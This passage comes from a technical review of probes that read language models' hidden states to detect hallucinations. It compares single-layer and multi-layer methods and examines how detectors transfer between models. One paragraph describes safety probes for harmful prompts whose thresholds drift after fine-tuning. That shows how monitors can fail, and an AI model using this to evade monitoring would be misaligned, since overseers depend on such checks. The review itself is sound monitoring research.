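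### What happens to methods that use many layers

Researchers have tested depth-aware methods on new data sets, with mixed results. TaT's average lead over a single-layer probe came largely from two test sets and partly from using more tokens. Azizian and colleagues cite a 2024 detector, InternalInspector, that uses the hidden states of all layers and still did significantly worse on unfamiliar data. ReDeEP fell to 0.516 when Dubanowska and colleagues applied it to SQuAD with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On another data set, Dolly, it scored 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.501 with the RAGTruth settings. The simpler probes in the SQuAD test also scored close to chance, so using several layers gave ReDeEP no visible advantage there.

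The experiments above on prompts, difficulty and the model's own answers all use one layer at a time. Even *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* used single layers for its transfer tests, although its method, LayerMix, combines five.

Averaging should help little if every layer's probe barely separates true statements from false ones on new data. If the gap between true and false scores is only 0.1 standard deviations at each layer, each probe has an AUROC of 0.528. With a correlation of 0.8 between layers, averaging all 32 would raise it only to 0.531. Averaging can also make results worse when some layers' probes score false statements above true ones. On negated city sentences, the reversed probes from layers 4 to 10 would cancel part of the correct signal from the middle layers.

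## Do depth-aware methods carry over better between models?

A claim that a method works across models can mean three things: the method works when researchers refit it on a second model, the same relative depth is best for reading both models, or a detector trained on one model works on another without refitting. Most papers show only that the method works after refitting, and single-layer probes do too. Users who read many layers don't have to find the right depth in each new model, but there is little evidence that reading many layers helps a trained detector work on another model.

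### Refitting the recipe

*Truth as a Trajectory* repeats its main experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, using four question sets instead of nine. Damirchi and colleagues trained a new LSTM and a new middle-layer probe on Qwen's hidden states. The table gives average accuracy on the three sets left out of training. The Llama-3.1-8B averages are recomputed over the same three sets.

| Training set | Llama, probe | Llama, TaT | Lead | Qwen, probe | Qwen, TaT | Lead |
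|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.9 | 80.5 | +5.6 | 74.7 | 83.7 | +8.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.4 | 82.0 | +6.6 | 72.1 | 85.6 | +13.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 64.6 | 82.4 | +17.8 | 66.0 | 82.7 | +16.7 |

StoryCloze again contributes the most to TaT's lead in Qwen. After training on OpenBookQA, TaT leads by 29.5 points on StoryCloze, 13.7 on ARC-Easy and 6.9 on ARC-Challenge. But TaT also compares better with the probe on the other sets than it did in Llama. After training on ARC-Easy, it beat the Qwen probe on both of the other science sets, by 6.6 and 9.1 points, whereas it lost to the Llama probe on both.

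The lead may be larger in Qwen partly because the baseline is weaker there, since truth probes in Qwen models often work best after the middle layer. Using a better layer for the baseline closed part of the gap in Llama, and the same check in Qwen would show how much of the 16.7-point lead depends on the choice of layer.

The TaT paper concludes that its method captures a fundamental property of how transformers process text, not something specific to one architecture. Refitting can't establish this, because the two LSTMs were trained on separate data and may have learned unrelated features that work equally well.

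LayerMix has the widest test of this kind. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* applies it to 25 models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three data sets each, choosing the layers and training new probes each time. LayerMix scored higher than the best single layer (the oracle layer) in 64 of the 75 cases, tied in eight and scored lower in three. The recipe is therefore reliable, but its gain over that layer is again tiny, at most 0.008 AUROC.

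Larger models mostly gave higher scores. On TruthfulQA, the oracle layer's score rose from 0.865 in Qwen2-0.5B to 0.979 in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper describes the increase as monotonic in every family, but on HaluEval the score fell from 0.970 to 0.965 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1.

### Reusing the depth

The same study lists the best single layer for three models of similar size. Relative depth is in brackets.

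| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 (0.44) | 12 (0.38) | 13 (0.41) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 (0.50) | 14 (0.44) | 14 (0.44) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) |

The best depth differs more between Llama and Qwen than between data sets within either model. Using Llama's depth of 0.44 on Qwen would mean reading layer 12 instead of layer 18. This may hurt performance only modestly if the probe is retrained, since the middle layer came close to the oracle layer on average. The best depth may also vary less within a model family. In all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 mentioned earlier, the best truth layer was at a depth between 0.64 and 0.80.

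Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found much wider variation. They had seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters read source documents and answers based on those documents. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model attended to the source, then identified the layer where this measure best separated faithful answers from unfaithful ones. They report that this layer fell between 18% and 86% of the way through the model, but their table, which covers five of the seven models, has values as low as 12%.

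| Task | Range of peak depth | LLaMA-3-3B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67–86% | 79% | 81% |
| Checking a claim | 43–83% | 57% | 56% |
| Summaries | 16–67% | 64% | 16% |
| Data-to-text | 12–71% | 43% | 12% |

The two LLaMA models peak at similar depths on the first two tasks but at very different depths on the others, so models in the same family don't always peak at the same depth. These peaks are for attention to a source, however, and a truth probe on the same models might peak elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention signal over all of RAGTruth peaks at 18% depth, far earlier than the truth probes above.

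A method that reads every layer spares the researcher from guessing where the signal peaks. A classifier refitted for each model can give weight to layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. But a classifier fitted only to Llama relies on the signal appearing at the same depths and in the same coordinates as in Llama.

### Why a probe can't simply move

A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, but the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 numbers, so the probe can't score them.

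A probe trained on one model may fail on another even if their hidden states have the same width. Suppose model A encodes truth in the first of two coordinates and topic in the second, and model B does the reverse. A's probe has weights (1, 0), so on B it ranks statements by topic. Its AUROC for truth is 0.5 if topic and truth are unrelated, although B's hidden states contain the same information as A's. More generally, you could rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust the weights that read and write them, and the model would give the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from different random starting points to use the same coordinates.

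TaT has the same difficulty at every layer, because its LSTM learns which coordinates of the displacements matter. Measures such as velocity, curvature and entropy partly avoid this, because such a rotation would not change them. A classifier trained on them could in principle run on another model, but it would still need a rule for matching layers. TriLens, for example, produces 12 fewer entropies for a 28-layer model than for a 32-layer one. Matching layers by relative depth could pair the strongest layer in one model with a weak layer in the other.

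### Models with a common ancestor

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so it may keep the same coordinates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with single-layer probes for harmful requests. Each probe was trained on one of four base models using 450 prompts, then applied unchanged to two successors of that model: a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts.

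This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned 17° to 35°. If a 30° turn were the only cause of loss, and both groups formed equal round clouds, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation available in the new model. In all four families, the probe kept more of the separation in the reasoning model than the angle alone would give, with values from 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probe gives little weight.

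The probes' ranking of prompts carried over to the reasoning models better than their threshold did. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A monitor can therefore behave differently after a model update even if its AUROC is unchanged. Tsatsos did not test truth probes. Their directions can depend heavily on the prompt format, so they might be harder to carry over to a chat model.

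Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a property closer to truth in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell answers supported by a given context from hallucinated ones, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. The scores for Vicuna-7B and the image-and-text models built on it had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, even when the researchers used different data for each model. The correlations between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B were 0.04 to 0.08.

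So descendants inherit which heads carry the signal, though this doesn't test whether the same probes would work on them. The low correlation with Mistral is partly unavoidable, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 5 in one model has no natural counterpart in an unrelated model, even if both have the same number of informative heads at that depth.

Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained on a base model also worked well on a fine-tuned version without further training, and much better than the logit lens. But this lens may mislead when used to track truth. It learned to predict the base model's final answers, so if fine-tuning changes how late layers process a statement, it may show the answer the base model would have given. A difference between the lens's prediction and the fine-tuned model's output could then come from an outdated lens as easily as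 from overwriting.

Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV process text with a running memory instead of attention over all earlier tokens. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found that the tuned lens also works on them. They fitted new lenses to these models, so the result is further evidence for the fitting method but doesn't show that a lens fitted to one architecture works on another.

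### Learning a map between models

For unrelated models, a researcher can learn how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, did this with six models that answer questions about images. Their method, OmniProbe, has four steps:

1. Train a probe on labelled answers from one source model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to detect hallucinated words, and freeze it. The probe reads hidden states compressed to 256 numbers.
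2. Run unlabelled answers written by a target model through both models, and pair up their hidden states word by word.
3. Fit a linear map from the target's states to the source's.
4. For new answers, run only the target model, map its states and apply the frozen probe.

The map W minimizes

Σ ‖W(u − μ_t) − (z − μ_s)‖² + λ‖W‖²

where u and z are the target's and source's states for the same word, and μ_t and μ_s are their averages. The last term penalizes large weights. No step uses labels for the target model's answers.

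The table compares the mapped probe with the best probe trained on each target's own labels. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that the probe flags.

| Target model | Hallucinated words | Mapped probe, AUROC | Mapped probe, F1 | Own labels, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0% | 0.907 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.0% | 0.930 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
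| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.7% | 0.921 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4% | 0.899 | 42.1 | 54.1 |

With a fifth target, Qwen3.5-4B, the average AUROC was 0.914. The F1 scores fall furthest where hallucinated words are rarest. The threshold may be the problem, because Shi and colleagues chose it on LLaVA, where nearly 16% of words are hallucinated, and reused it everywhere.

GLM's hidden states are as wide as LLaVA's, so an older method that aligns the main directions of variation without pairing words could run on them. That method reached an AUROC of only 0.516, confirming that equal width is not enough for good transfer. Adding a nonlinear correction to the linear map did not change the average AUROC.

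OmniProbe reads only the middle layer of each model, so its success can't come from tracking information across layers. Step 3 also limits the method, because the map learns to predict how LLaVA would represent the target's text. If the target's hidden states contain knowledge that LLaVA lacks, the map isn't trained to preserve it, and the frozen probe was never trained to use it.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits a similar linear map between language models. A probe retrained after the mapping recovered almost all of its normal performance on most data sets. This shows that the information survives the map, but not that the probe's old weights still work, which weakens the case for transfer. The paper also moved a direction that controls the language of the reply from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Those layers have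 almost the same relative depth, 0.77 and 0.79.

### Training a detector for models it has never seen

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) attempted the hardest kind of transfer, to new model families without fitting a map to the new model. They first looked for features that carry over between models. For each of five pairs of models, they trained a small neural network on one model's features and tested it on the other's.

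| Features | AUROC on the other model |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks of coordinates | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three kinds of relation | 0.69–0.73 |

Relations between layers, the most direct test of whether depth helps, did worst of the four relational features and worse than perplexity, which needs no training and scored about 0.63. The combined features did best, but they add layers and blocks of coordinates to the token relations, so we can't attribute the gain to depth alone.

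It's also unclear whether the relations between hidden states, such as the distance between two tokens' states, are what carries over. They only set the weights in each feature, which is a weighted average of hidden states and so still uses the model's own coordinates. Comparing these features with equal-weight averages of the same states would show whether the relations matter.

The full method learns the relations instead of fixing them by formula. Deng and colleagues trained it on models from two families and tested it on the third, using answers the models wrote themselves. It averaged 0.794 to 0.830 over seven benchmarks on six Llama and Qwen models. The best method without training scored 0.707 to 0.737, and earlier trained detectors scored close to 0.5.

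Much of that lead comes from training for transfer. Each step holds out one of the training models and favours updates that also help on that model. Without this, the average for the three Llama models fell by 0.067 to 0.080, leaving CHORD only slightly ahead of the best untrained method. The models answer questions from the same benchmarks, so a detector could also score higher by recognizing questions that most models get wrong. A classifier given only the question would be a useful control.

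CHORD is the best evidence that a method using many layers can work on unfamiliar models. Training a one-layer version in the same way would show how much the other layers contribute.

### When one model reads another's text

Observer-model detectors avoid the mismatch in coordinates. A second model reads the finished answer, and a probe trained on that model's hidden states checks it. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses this design with a linear probe. Such detectors can check answers from a closed model, but their success doesn't show that two models represent truth alike, because the probe only uses the second model's hidden states.

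Detectors often work almost as well on text from another model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested detectors for five models on one another's answers, and their AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the scores for the model's own answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* found that a detector generally did best on its own model's answers to TriviaQA questions. For any given set of answers, though, the best detector was typically the one on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, possibly because larger models encode more of the relevant facts.

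When the input includes the source document, the reader's size matters less. Singh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their seven readers, and the best AUROCs on RAGTruth were all between 0.814 and 0.837. The classifiers combine eighteen signals, including an external hallucination detector and word overlap with the source, so internal states only partly explain these scores. Singh and colleagues also report similar scores for answers from six models, including GPT-4. But their processed data didn't include which model wrote each answer, and they formed the six groups artificially, so the comparison can't show that the detector works equally well for all six.

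Shi and colleagues compared their mapped probe with an observer, a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model, on answers from Qwen3.5-4B. Neither had used labels for that model's answers. The observer reached an F1 of 64.5, against 47.8 for the mapped probe, but it had the advantage of being larger and of using labelled answers from five models instead of one.

An observer can judge only from the text and its own knowledge. If a company fine-tunes a model on private records and the model then misstates one of them, an observer that never learned the records may have no way to notice. A probe on the model's own hidden states might still find the correct fact.
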